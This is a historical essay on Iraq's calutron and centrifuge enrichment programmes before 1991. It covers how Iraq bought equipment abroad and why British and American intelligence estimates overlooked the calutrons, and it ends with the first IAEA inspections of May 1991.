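Iraq turned to centrifuges late, partly because of a quarrel within the program. In August 1987 the diffusion group left Tuwaitha for a new centre at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and began working on centrifuges there. Its head, Mahdi al-Ubeidy, now reported to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had no authority over Jafar at the time. Inspectors mostly attributed the move to conflict between Ubeidy and Jafar and to the group's belief that the calutrons were progressing too slowly. In Hamza's version, Ubeidy had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium by diffusion, failed when Kamel challenged him to do it, and blamed Jafar for not supporting him. Iraq had two rival enrichment organisations reporting to different men until late 1988, when Kamel took control of almost the whole program.

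Ubeidy's group began with an oil-bearing centrifuge that American researchers had described in open publications. It vibrated badly because the engineers' own machining had left the rotating parts unbalanced, which they realised only after buying a sophisticated German balancing machine. In 1989 they switched to a more efficient type with magnetic bearings, for which they needed secret designs.

Iraq got help with centrifuges from Germans who had worked on them. In the spring of 1988 the Iraqi centrifuge group approached H+H Metalform, a German firm that was already helping Iraq make missiles. That August two centrifuge experts, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, travelled to Baghdad with the firm's staff and handed over secret assembly drawings. Stemmler later supplied about 70 classified technical reports. A third expert, Karl Heinz Schaab, brought carbon-fibre tubes and about 90 more reports,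 and helped assemble test equipment. The Iraqis valued him because he was "very good with his hands". In 1989 about 20 Iraqis attended courses at Interatom, a German company that built centrifuge cascades. By their own account, they slipped into closed areas there and copied the layout of the pipes.

With this help the group progressed quickly. In 1990 it tested a centrifuge with one of Schaab's rotors at 1.9 separative work units a year, according to the Wisconsin Project. The separative work unit measures the effort that enrichment takes, and producing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200. A thousand such machines would have produced nearly 10 kilograms a year, which was the program's goal.

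Iraq was far from having 1,000 centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group describes one centrifuge running on a test stand and buildings under construction for a small cascade. Iraqi officials said they had planned to start up the 1,000-machine plant in 1994. The Wisconsin Project gives a slower schedule, with 100 machines in operation by mid-1993 and 500 in early 1996. Iraqi officials also told the IAEA that they had no project of equal priority to produce industrial quantities of the uranium gas that centrifuges need.

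The calutron program was therefore ahead in January 1991. It had a production hall and a trained but overstretched staff, and in nine years it had made more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002), a secret paper released in 2023, also called calutrons the leading candidate for producing bomb material at the time of the war. It judged that the centrifuges had been on track to make enough for a weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s. But the lead was smaller than the difference in investment suggests, because Ubeidy's group had a proven foreign design to copy, while Jafar's still had to make its own machines reliable.

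### How close Iraq was to a bomb

The IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq had aimed to have its first weapon in 1991. The planning study of September 1987 shows how the calutrons might have met that date. Its author expected Tarmiya to produce the first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium by August 1991 if it started with 1.7 tonnes of uranium already enriched to 2.5 percent, or in about January 1993 if it started with natural uranium. Iraq owned 1.77 tonnes of 2.6 percent enriched uranium from Italy, but it was under IAEA safeguards and Iraq never diverted it. The author later denied knowing which uranium his superiors had in mind. In the late 1980s, Iraq looked abroad for enriched uranium outside safeguards, apparently without success.

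Albright added the known delay of 6 to 12 months to the installation schedule. On that basis, Iraq would have produced its first 15 kilograms between mid-1993 and January 1994 with natural uranium, or in the first half of 1992 with enriched feed. The summary printed above Davis and Kay's article gives 18 to 30 months to enough material for a bomb, which leads to similar dates if counted from January 1991. All these dates assume that the separators would have worked as designed.

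The eight R120 separators at Tarmiya were not working as designed. In November 1990, their best month, they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which Albright puts at 5 percent of the design value. The total current in a separator rarely exceeded 400 milliamperes. At that rate, a full hall of 70 machines would have needed about 40 years to collect a significant quantity of uranium-235. Iraq would surely have done better. Its engineers had come to treat the first line as a research stage, and in November the operators at Tuwaitha had greatly improved one prototype by moving its collectors. Albright thinks the problems would probably have added at least a year or two to the earliest possible dates, so Iraq would have had its first bomb's worth from natural uranium in about the mid-1990s.

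People who had met the Iraqi engineers tended to be more impressed. Davis and Kay found that the equipment was built to the highest standards and thought the staff had solved the relevant problems on the prototypes, though they did not know whether all 70 machines could have reached their design values. In its 1997 United Nations report, the IAEA counted HEU production with calutrons among the tasks in which Iraq was close to success or well advanced.

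The monthly progress reports deserve more weight than the interviews. Jafar led inspectors in 1991 to believe that he had solved many of the problems of starting and running the separators. But the reports, which his staff wrote for internal use, list persistent trouble with unreliable ion sources and badly made vacuum liners and chambers. They support the doubts about large-scale production that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in September 1991. They do not show that the plant was bound to fail, however. Albright sees no reason why Tarmiya, and later Ash Sharqat, could not have come near full operation if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. After the invasion, the government turned to a crash program that would use safeguarded reactor fuel, because neither enrichment route could supply HEU in time.

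The progress of the bomb itself is less clear. The Wisconsin Project reports that inspectors believed Iraq had a successful design and lacked only the material to fuel it. The IAEA was more cautious in 1997, because it had found no evidence to confirm what stage the design had reached when work stopped. According to Albright, inspectors thought Iraq could have finished an explosive device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had overcome certain technical problems. That device would have been about 120 centimetres across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which needed a warhead of 70 to 80 centimetres. By Iraq's own account, a missile large enough to carry it would not have been ready until 1993.

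## What the purchases and buildings showed to outsiders

Inspectors learned most of what they know about Iraq's calutrons from documents and interviews after the war. Before 1991, a foreigner could come across the program only by dealing with its buyers, working on its buildings or seeing a site from the air. According to *EMIS Procurement*, an Institute for Science and International Security case study on exportcontrols.info, Jafar's staff began buying abroad in 1982 because Iraqi factories could not yet make most of the equipment. No country explicitly controlled the goods they wanted, but the staff still took care to hide what each order was for.

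### Iron and copper for the magnets

The magnets needed cores of soft iron, which magnetizes easily. Tarmiya's 90 separators required about 10,000 tonnes of it. During the 1980s Iraq bought more than 5,600 tonnes from six European companies, including 3,600 tonnes for Tarmiya. It planned to cast the rest at home, but its foundry could not make iron of the right quality until June 1990.

The eighth inspection report of the IAEA (1991) describes two orders placed with a large West European foundry. Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered six iron pieces, which the foundry shipped directly to Iraq. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces. Six of these matched the Iraqi order exactly, twelve were halves of the same shape, and the other ten were parts of the outer frame that carries the magnetic field from one pole back to the other. The foundry sent all 28 to a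 German seaport, and from there they went to Iraq.

The castings were for magnets about 4.5 metres across, but Iraqi workshops did the final machining. The inspectors concluded that until this machining, the iron "provided no clue" to its purpose. An electrical company has many uses for large pieces of iron. The foundry's managers could have worked out from the matching specifications that both customers were supplying one project, but not what the project was. People at the Iraqi plant that finished the castings said they knew no more than that, and that someone arrived with specifications and took everything away when the work was done.

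The copper was easier to recognise. Between 1983 and 1990 the Finnish firm Outokumpu delivered about 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor. By the UN embargo in August 1990, Iraq had received about 540 tonnes for its production machines, almost enough for Tarmiya. Cooling water runs through the middle of such a conductor, so the seller could tell that somebody in Iraq was winding very large coils. Physics laboratories and some industrial furnaces use such coils. Iraqi officials said the orders had worried them because the conductor was so specialised, but Outokumpu apparently never voiced suspicion.

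### Power supplies and smaller parts

Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies of a kind that very few companies make. Iraqi officials feared that large orders would alert a supplier's government. They bought about 40, from seven firms in Germany, Denmark, Italy and the United States, and set out to build the rest in Iraq from imported components.

One of the American firms, Universal Voltronics, agreed in December 1988 to sell six power supplies for about $1 million. The buyer certified that they were for radio-frequency generators, heating equipment and high-voltage tests, and these uses fitted their general specifications. But five of the six had to hold their voltage as steadily as a calutron requires. The radius of an ion's path depends on its mass multiplied by the voltage, so a voltage rise of 3 parts in 235, or about 1.3 percent, sends uranium-235 where uranium-238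 should land. A calutron's power supply has to stay well within that margin, while ordinary heating equipment has little need to. An engineer who knew about calutrons might have noticed this from a single order.

NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2009) records what may be the same sale. In the late 1980s an American firm exported about $1.2 million worth of high-voltage generators to Iraq, supposedly for induction welding. The generators were not on the American list of goods with both nuclear and civilian uses, so no other government department had to review the sale. American officials concluded only later that the generators were for calutrons.

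Other sellers saw even less of the program. A Polish firm and a Chinese one machined parts to hold the coils. An Italian firm made about 2,100 pieces for the ion sources and collectors, which are the most distinctive parts of a calutron. Vacuum pumps came from Germany, Switzerland and Japan. Iraqi engineers believed they could have made the pumps themselves, but were confident they could buy enough without arousing suspicion. French and British companies supplied graphite of a grade that needed no export permit.

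### The firm that built Tarmiya

The foreigners who spent longest near the calutrons worked for FDSP, a Yugoslav state company that specialised in military factories. It designed and built Tarmiya between September 1986 and September 1990. Its client, an Iraqi industrial company, said the site would make heavy military equipment in large workshops, with machine tools that used a lot of electricity. FDSP's engineers drew the plans in the client's offices, and the drawings never left. Iraqi officials said the Yugoslavs, who often worked for Iraq's arms industry, seldom asked about particular buildings. Those who did were told that the building was a "technological hall" or something similar.

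Once FDSP had handed over a group of buildings, its staff could no longer enter them. Iraqi engineers began installing calutrons in January 1990, so the Yugoslavs worked for about eight months on a site that contained calutrons without seeing one. They did notice that the client's supervisor often had to consult somebody else before making a technical decision. FDSP concluded that another company was supplying the technology, which was nearly right, but wrongly guessed that the company was West European.

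This account comes largely from Iraqi officials, who may have wanted to protect a supplier. NTI gives a different version from Khidhir Hamza's memoirs, in which Iraq signed a $600 million deal with Yugoslavs in 1987 for a magnetic enrichment factory. The builders may have known what they were building, or Hamza may simply have described the plant that way afterwards. His price is doubtful, since exportcontrols.info puts the contract at just over $100 million, close to the figure in an Iraqi document.

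### Tarmiya from the air

A satellite could photograph Tarmiya's five major buildings and its 175-megawatt substation, but much of the rest of the electrical system was out of sight. Davis and Kay describe a buried 30-kilovolt line from a larger substation several kilometres away, and more buried cables from the site's own substation to the main hall. A long building stood on either side of the hall, with a row of doors and a one-megawatt transformer behind each door. The two buildings held 132 transformers, almost two megawatts for every separator the hall was designed to hold. A smaller hall for the second stage of enrichment had its own building with 25 transformers.

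The story the Yugoslavs had heard also fitted the photographs, because a factory full of heavy machine tools needs large halls and plenty of power. The chemistry buildings fitted it less well, because they had massive air filters that stop fine particles from escaping, which a machine shop would hardly need. The power supply was far too large for a centrifuge plant, but not for gaseous diffusion or several ordinary industries.

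Analysts often judge how important a site is by how well its owner protects it. Tarmiya had no visible air defences and no rings of fences. Inspectors later found that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so the site hardly needed fences of its own. Its twin at Ash Sharqat had no foreign contractor, so outsiders could see it only in overhead images. If analysts had noticed that its buildings matched Tarmiya's, they would have had good reason to study both sites, but the terrain at Ash Sharqat forced the builders to spread the buildings over three separate areas, which made the likeness harder to see.

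In January 1991, during the first week of the war, Jane's Defence Weekly reported on Soviet satellite photographs of a site in northern Iraq next to hydroelectric plants. The article's summary in *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, says that an American nuclear specialist who examined diagrams of the site thought it might be a centrifuge or gaseous diffusion plant. Nobody in the summary suggests calutrons, although cheap hydroelectric power was one of the things that made them practical for Iraq.

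### The purchases that raised alarms

Western governments had noticed that Iraq was shopping for a nuclear program. By 1989, according to FAS's *Early Western Assessments*, American intelligence presumed that Iraq wanted the ability to make a nuclear explosive, because it was buying nuclear-related goods that it had no immediate need for, sometimes through front companies. Several warnings and seizures followed:

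- June 1989: American intelligence agencies warned senior officials that Matrix Churchill, a company near Cleveland, was a front for Iraqi arms buyers, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms*.
- March 1990: British customs officers at Heathrow airport seized parts for bomb triggers. CNS identifies them as American-made detonation capacitors, which release the burst of current that sets off a bomb's explosives. The buyers had also discussed krytrons, a type of very fast switch, with US customs agents, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*.
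- Mid-1990: The White House stopped a shipment of industrial furnaces that could have melted and cast metal for nuclear weapons.
- 19 July 1990: State Department experts told the Secretary of State that Iraq was working on nuclear weapons and recommended stricter export controls, in a memo that the Los Angeles Times (1992) later described.
- 1990: German customs officers stopped several hundred centrifuge end caps and baffles from a Swiss firm. The UN embargo later held up nearly all of a 50-tonne order of maraging steel, the special steel used for centrifuge rotors.

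The enrichment-related purchases pointed to centrifuges. In March 1991 Albright and the journalist Mark Hibbs listed the known purchases in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to CNS's summary of the article, the enrichment goods included ring magnets, maraging steel, and machines for shaping rotor tubes and end caps, all for centrifuges.

Some centrifuge equipment was also recognisable on sight. One shaping machine came with tools made for rotors, and an electron-beam welder had a special fixture to hold a rotor tube. The IAEA judged that the intermediaries who handled such machines must have known what they were for, or could reasonably have worked it out. It did not extend that judgment to the iron castings, which it considered "a different matter".

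At least one Iraqi request might have alarmed observers whatever enrichment method they expected. By its own account, Iraq asked Brazil in December 1989 or January 1990 for about five tonnes of low-enriched uranium outside safeguards, and Brazil refused. Iraq had no power reactor that could use so much, so the most likely purpose was further enrichment. Observers could not have inferred the method from the request, because low-enriched uranium is a useful starting material for both centrifuges and calutrons.

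In the most revealing case, the US Department of Commerce blocked a 1990 shipment of vacuum pumps from CVC, a firm in Rochester, New York, after customs inspectors decided that Iraq could use them to enrich uranium. An American official later said that everyone had "assumed" the pumps were for centrifuges, but by June 1991 officials thought they had been meant for calutrons. If so, the United States stopped a calutron purchase before the war and took it for more evidence of centrifuges. This account rests on a single article by Hibbs in the trade journal Nucleonics Week, and the officials may have reinterpreted the pumps too quickly once they knew about the calutrons.

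### What control lists recorded

The two international lists of nuclear exports, kept by associations of supplier countries called the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, did not include calutron equipment. This affected both what Iraq could buy and what governments knew about its purchases. A company that wants to export a listed item must apply for a licence and state what the goods are, how many there are, who is buying them and for what purpose. With enough applications, officials can add up orders from different sellers, none of whom knows about all of them. A company selling an unlisted item doesn't have to apply, so the record of the sale stays with the company.

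Even recorded purchases did not always raise suspicion. In February 1989 the Commerce Department licensed the chemical company Du Pont to sell Iraq a fluorinated lubricant for vacuum pumps. The buyer was a state company for oil projects, and the departments of State and Energy did not object, according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times (1991). Inspectors later found nuclear-grade fluorinated pump oil among Iraq's centrifuge supplies. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* counts more than $1.5 billion in sensitive American exports to Iraq that the Commerce Department licensed between 1985 and 1990. Maraging steel, carbon-fibre rotors and machines for shaping metal rotors were also controlled, but Davis and Kay report that Iraq had them in abundance.

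Suspicion did not always depend on whether an item was on an export control list. According to the Wisconsin Project, the Commerce Department told the furnaces' maker, Consarc of New Jersey, in 1989 that it needed no licence, even though company officials worried that the equipment could help Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Iraq said it wanted the furnaces to make artificial limbs for war victims. Pentagon officials heard of the sale, and the White House intervened when the furnaces were already in their crates. According to JTA's *White House Fearing Intentions Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq*, officials told the company that the problem was the buyer's intentions, not the equipment. Officials could have stopped shipments of soft iron or copper on the same grounds if anyone had raised doubts about them.

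Two people are known to have had doubts about calutron-related purchases or inquiries, both in the 1970s. When Jafar's engineer asked about the large magnet at CERN in 1979, he said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one was conventional. The physicist in charge mentioned the contradiction to Andre Gsponer, who knew about the wartime calutrons and guessed the real purpose. Gsponer wrote a warning about Iraq for the 1980 treaty review conference, but it never reached the delegates. By his own account in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, he removed the chapter on enrichment before sending them the paper, partly because he feared for his own safety and that of former colleagues.

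The other doubter was the head of IONEX, a company that made ion sources. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) gives Hamza's version of what happened. The IONEX head travelled to Baghdad to check on a large order, could not get anyone in the physics department to see him, and held up the delivery. Hamza later met him in Italy and told him that the sources were for ion implantation, or firing ions into a material to change its properties. Iraq then got the sources. Albright and O'Neill found inconsistencies in Hamza's interviews that he never resolved, so the details are uncertain. Even in Hamza's account, the suspicion came from Israeli warnings and Iraq's French reactor and had little to do with the ion sources.

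### Whether the quantities should have been enough

Davis and Kay leave open whether intelligence agencies should have wondered why Iraq was buying so many ordinary parts. The best argument that they should have is that the Iraqis themselves worried the copper would give them away and did not dare order power supplies in bulk. Electrical manufacturing could explain the iron, a physics laboratory the hollow copper, and a heating plant the power supplies, but it is hard to think of a single civilian project in Iraq that needed all three, including enough iron for roughly a hundred 50-ton magnets.

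Nobody outside Iraq had the whole list, however, and it would have been hard to compile. In December 1991, even with inspectors in Iraq and help from one foundry's management, the IAEA had traced only two orders, for 34 pieces of iron in all. It inferred that other foundries must have been involved because there were so many pieces in Iraq and because the foundry said it could have had a larger order if it had worked faster. Before the war, an agency would have had to find six iron suppliers without a single licence application to start from. Even a complete count of the power supplies would have come to only about 40.

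The copper is the exception, because one company, Outokumpu, sold all of it. An agency that had calutrons in mind could have asked Outokumpu what it was selling to Iraq, or asked the few makers of high-voltage power supplies about their Iraqi customers. The answer about copper alone would have justified a close look at any Iraqi site with a substation as large as Tarmiya's. Because no control list led agencies to gather these figures routinely, the most likely reason to collect them would have been a suspicion that Iraq was building calutrons.

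## What British and American analysts estimated before the war

The published parts of prewar British and American estimates give no sign that analysts suspected a calutron program. When British analysts estimated how soon Iraq could have a bomb, they assumed that it would enrich uranium only with centrifuges, and American analysts expected the same. Both governments did consider that Iraq might avoid enrichment by taking fuel from its research reactors, and Iraq was working on this.

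### American estimates before the invasion of Kuwait

American analysts had worried about reactor fuel for years. In October 1979 they thought Iraq might turn highly enriched reactor fuel into a weapon, most likely in 1983–84, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (1979), a Washington institute that collects declassified documents. Iraq could do so only by ending safeguards or conspicuously breaking them. Making enough plutonium for one bomb in the research reactors would take at least two years of round-the-clock work. The analysts considered a centrifuge plant very unlikely.

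By 1989 the Osirak reactor had been destroyed and Iraq was buying centrifuge parts. That year, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraqi Military Developments Through 1992* estimated that Iraq would not have a nuclear device before the mid to late 1990s because it lacked expertise and a ready supply of fissionable material.

That November the American agencies issued their main pre-war judgement, National Intelligence Estimate 36.2. Its conclusion appears in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991). John Kriese, who ran the agency's nuclear energy division and chaired the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC), prepared these notes for a secret briefing in April 1991. Most agencies thought Iraq could probably develop a device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign technical help. The State Department's intelligence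 bureau and the Department of Energy thought Iraq could not do so before the late 1990s, even with help. A weapon within two to four years was "highly unlikely", because it would require substantial foreign assistance and a secret source of weapon-grade material.

According to Kriese's notes, in 1989 and 1990 the agencies knew of nuclear activities at only two sites in Iraq, Tuwaitha and Al Qaim. A phosphate plant at Al Qaim recovered uranium ore as a by-product. When the agencies issued their estimate, builders had been working on Tarmiya for three years, and Iraqi engineers were about to install the first calutrons there.

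The condition about foreign help also applied better to centrifuges than to calutrons. The CIA later described the calutron effort as largely indigenous, so an analyst watching for foreign experts would have learned little about it.

By early 1990, according to FAS, Western observers were certain that Iraq intended to build a secret centrifuge plant. They thought Iraq was still at an early stage and doubted that it could have a weapon before 1995 without significant support. In a July 1990 missile assessment, CIA analysts wrote that Iraq's purchases strongly suggested a nuclear weapons program. They thought a nuclear warhead was possible before the end of the decade, depending on foreign help. The assessment was posted by The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents.

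### The British estimate of September 1990

On 27 September 1990, eight weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, the JIC set out a timetable. Extracts appear in the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a British official inquiry usually called the Butler Review after its chairman. Without significant outside help, the JIC judged, Iraq would need:

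- at least three years to be able to produce fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium fit for a bomb;
- one more year to accumulate enough for one device;
- a further year or more, so 1995 at the earliest, to have enough for three or four weapons.

Counted from the date of the paper, that puts the material for a first device in the autumn of 1994.

Butler's committee found that the JIC had assumed Iraq was using only centrifuges when it set this timetable. American analysts had made the same assumption more deliberately. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that they had discounted calutrons as inefficient and slow, based on American experience in the 1940s.

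### Reactor fuel and the crash program

In the same September paper, the JIC considered whether Iraq could make a single bomb much sooner through a "crash programme". Iraq would have to take nuclear material from its civil sites in breach of safeguards and recover the unburnt uranium from reactor fuel. It would also need firing systems and explosive parts ready to go into a device. The JIC thought it conceivable that Iraq could have one untested weapon, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, by the end of 1990 if it met all these conditions and had started processing the fuel when it invaded Kuwait. There were some indications that Saddam Hussein might have authorised such a project, but the JIC judged the technical difficulties "virtually insurmountable" in the time available.

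The American JAEIC examined the same danger in a November 1990 paper, which Kriese summarised for Congress. The JAEIC found that Iraq had enough safeguarded material for at least one device and the equipment to recover it, but had probably not finished the work needed for a reliable bomb design. The agencies stood by their 1989 estimate, except in the case of a crash program.

The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from the American inquiry into the intelligence failures before the 2003 war, describes the November 1990 judgement a little differently. According to the report, the agencies expected no weapon until the late 1990s because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated program. That is closer to what the two dissenting departments thought in 1989 than to the majority view. The reasoning was also weak, because analysts were unlikely to detect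 a program devoted mostly to machines nobody was looking for.

The public heard a more alarming version. On 18 November the New York Times, citing British, American and Israeli experts, reported that Iraq could have a small nuclear stock in two to ten years, according to a Navy chronology on GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's Gulf War website. Within days President Bush and his advisers spoke of a much nearer threat. Reports then described a new Special National Intelligence Estimate, in which officials said a crash program could produce a crude device in as little as six months to a year. Earlier estimates had commonly been five to ten years.

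These figures describe different things, so one is not a revision of the other. The New York Times explained in 1991 that American analysts had thought Iraq might make one crude device in less than a year and was five to ten years from producing weapons in series. The shorter estimate was for uranium Iraq already had, and the longer one was for uranium it had yet to enrich.

Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, attacked the short estimate before a Senate committee on 30 November. In *Testimony*, Milhollin (1990) counted 12.4 kilograms of French uranium at 93 percent enrichment and about ten kilograms of Soviet uranium at 80 percent. Together they contained about 19.5 kilograms of uranium-235, somewhat less than the IAEA's significant quantity and too little for a bomb of the Hiroshima type, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Iraq would have needed an implosion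 bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core, and there was no clear evidence that it had mastered one. The French uranium was also slightly radioactive from use, and Iraq would have had to separate it chemically from an aluminium alloy.

Milhollin accused the administration of misleading the public, but he did not question its assumption that Iraq would enrich uranium with centrifuges. His own long-term forecast depended on how fast Iraq could build them, and it had only a handful running experimentally. The press made the same assumption. In December the Sunday Times of London reported that Iraq might have a bomb in as little as a year. Its evidence included a factory for making centrifuges, according to the South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*.

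The Washington Institute's policy brief *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (29 November 1990) gave most credence to estimates that Iraq could have a primitive device within a few months but was several years from a sophisticated capability. But it warned that any estimate was uncertain because the United States did not know how far Iraq had got.

The JIC returned to the subject on 4 December, after IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq. It had no reason to think the inspection flawed, so it concluded that Iraq had not diverted the fuel by 22 November. If Iraq diverted it immediately afterwards, it might in ideal circumstances have one untested device by mid-1991, although the JIC still thought the obstacles almost certainly too great. The JIC thought Iraq was unlikely to obtain fissile material or a finished weapon from another country. It still judged that Iraq was at least three years from producing fissile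 material through enrichment and at least another year from turning it into a weapon.

The indications that the JIC had noticed in September were probably right. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq admitted that it had begun a crash program in August 1990 to build a weapon within a year from safeguarded fuel. Iraq said it gave up because the IAEA would have noticed. The JIC thought a shortage of fissile material was a more basic flaw in the plan, and that it was very unlikely Iraq had been three months from a weapon, as Kamel reportedly claimed. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) was less dismissive, estimating that the project would have yielded one or two weapons, though no sooner than 1991.

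Whether Iraq had enough material depends on how much uranium its bomb needed. Iraqi planners had aimed to get a first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from Tarmiya. The French fuel alone fell short of that amount, but the French and Soviet fuel together would have been enough if Iraq lost little in processing. The lack of a test might not have stopped Iraq, since, according to exportcontrols.info, Jafar later told inspectors that Iraq had not planned to test until it had a few weapons.

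### How a missing route changes the answer

Considering reactor fuel did not make up for overlooking calutrons. A country that pursues several routes to a bomb gets its first bomb from whichever route finishes first. Omitting the fastest route therefore makes the estimated date of the first bomb too late, while omitting a slower one leaves it unchanged.

The same holds for probabilities. Suppose one route has a probability p₁ of producing a bomb by a certain date and another has a probability p₂. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is:

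P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, centrifuges have a 10 percent chance of producing a bomb by a chosen date, and calutrons have an independent 40 percent chance. The chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, so the chance of a bomb is 46 percent. An analyst who considers only centrifuges would estimate 10 percent.

If the same analyst adds reactor fuel, with an invented chance of 5 percent, the estimate rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. Including calutrons as well would raise it to almost 49 percent. Adding a route that is unlikely to work changes the estimate little, and the JIC thought the obstacles to using reactor fuel were virtually insurmountable.

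Iraq's routes were not really independent, because they competed for money and staff, and political trouble could have stopped all of them at once. But however the two enrichment routes are linked, the chance that at least one succeeds must be between 40 percent, the better route's chance, and 50 percent, the sum of the two, which is far above 10 percent in either case.

All the routes also needed a working bomb design. If Iraq had an even chance of having one by the chosen date, regardless of how the enrichment went, the 46 percent would fall to 23 and the 10 percent to 5. The estimate that left out calutrons would still be too low by a factor of more than four.

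The JIC's estimate was particularly prone to this kind of error because it gave a minimum time. "At least three years" means that no route is faster, so a single overlooked route can make it false. The discovery of calutrons would not have contradicted a forecast of the most likely date for a centrifuge bomb.

Overlooking one route to a bomb can only make the estimated date later, but misjudging the remaining routes can make it earlier or later. An analyst who overestimates how quickly centrifuges will progress may therefore arrive at roughly the right date for a first bomb without knowing how the country would make it.

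### The revision of October 1991

American analysts moved their estimated date for an Iraqi bomb later before they moved it earlier. In a report of 14 February 1991, during the bombing, the JAEIC listed several more suspected nuclear sites. They included one near Samarra that it suspected of producing centrifuges and an "unidentified production facility" at Mosul, possibly the factory that made feed for the calutrons. Neither Tarmiya nor Ash Sharqat appears among the sites in Kriese's notes. By late April the Defense Intelligence Agency did not know where the safeguarded reactor fuel was, but it believed that bombing had severely damaged or destroyed every known facility that could process it. The agency concluded that Iraq's ability to make a bomb from home-produced material had been "pushed back to the next century".

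On 11 July, four days after Iraq admitted to the calutrons, the JIC reported that Iraq had investigated four enrichment methods and had made the most progress with electromagnetic separation. The JIC had also received intelligence that Iraq had already produced enough material for a bomb. It did not believe this, and the IAEA later supported its view. But the JIC acknowledged how little it knew and could not rule out that Iraq had made more material than it had thought.

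In September inspectors seized a large collection of documents on the weapons program. On 3 October the JIC concluded that, without the war, Iraq could have made its first nuclear weapon by 1993. The Committee of Privy Counsellors describes this as at least two years earlier than the pre-war assessment. That overstates the change, because 1995 had been the JIC's date for a stockpile of three or four weapons. For a first weapon, the September 1990 paper implied the autumn of 1994 and the December paper the end of that year. The JIC had therefore brought forward its date for a first weapon by between nine months and two years, depending on which part of 1993 it meant.

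The table sets the pre-war estimates for each route beside later evidence.

| Route to a first bomb | Pre-war estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | JIC: late 1994 at the earliest | CIA: enough HEU by the mid-to-late 1990s |
| Calutrons | None | Albright: enough HEU between mid-1993 and January 1994 if the machines worked as designed; about the mid-1990s given their faults |
| Safeguarded reactor fuel | JIC: mid-1991 in ideal circumstances, but very unlikely | Washington Institute: no sooner than 1991; JIC in 1995: too little material |

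Calutrons probably account for most of the revision. Better information about centrifuges would have given the JIC no reason to choose an earlier date, since that program was, if anything, behind the JIC's timetable. The crash program can't explain the change either, because Iraq did not admit to it until 1995. The new date fits the design schedule of the calutron plant.

Bomb design may explain some of the change in the JIC's estimate. In December 1990 the JIC had allowed at least a year for turning fissile material into a weapon, and documents seized in September 1991 showed that Iraq was already working on this. If the JIC decided that the bomb could be ready by the time the uranium was, it could have cut up to a year from its estimate without changing its view of enrichment. But Western experts quoted after the war, in a press abstract copied on acamedia.info, thought Iraq would have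 needed one or two more years for the weapon and at least two or three for the uranium. In that case, faster design work would have made little difference unless the uranium also came sooner. The committee doesn't break down the JIC's reasoning, so how much each cause contributed remains an inference.

The 1993 date was probably too early. It is plausible only if the calutrons had soon begun to work as designed, and they were far from doing so. If Albright's later date of about the mid-1990s is right, the JIC's original date was at least as accurate as its correction. Assuming that Iraq was using only centrifuges made the estimate too late in principle, but the calutrons' faults removed most of the difference. The American estimate of the late 1990s was further off, by perhaps two to four years.

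Military planners also needed to know where the program was, and analysts were much more wrong about that than about when it might succeed. On 16 January 1991, just before the bombing began, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites. FAS reports that inspectors eventually found more than twenty and classed sixteen of them as main facilities.

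## How the program was found in 1991

### A chance hit on Tarmiya

During the war, coalition analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory, but they had apparently not planned an early raid on it. Then an American plane, diverted from another mission, fired a few rockets into its largest building. Davis and Kay report that reconnaissance images soon showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out. This convinced the planners that the site was important. Large air raids later destroyed both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, probably because somebody had noticed that the two had identical buildings. Iraqi staff at Tarmiya said that B-52 bombers took part.

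Analysts could tell from the evacuation that Tarmiya held something valuable, but they still did not know what the plant was for, because the staff of a missile factory would also have rushed to save their machines. Much of the plant's equipment was gone by the time of the big raids, and most of what inspectors photographed on Iraqi trucks that June had come from there.

### The first inspection, May 1991

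The first inspection team, about 35 people led by Demetrius Perricos of the IAEA's safeguards department, reached Iraq in mid-May. It was looking for the suspected centrifuge program and the highly enriched reactor fuel that governments had feared Iraq might turn into a bomb.

The inspectors soon found the fuel. According to Thorne, who led a later inspection, Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. The staff readily showed the inspectors where it was and helped them measure it.

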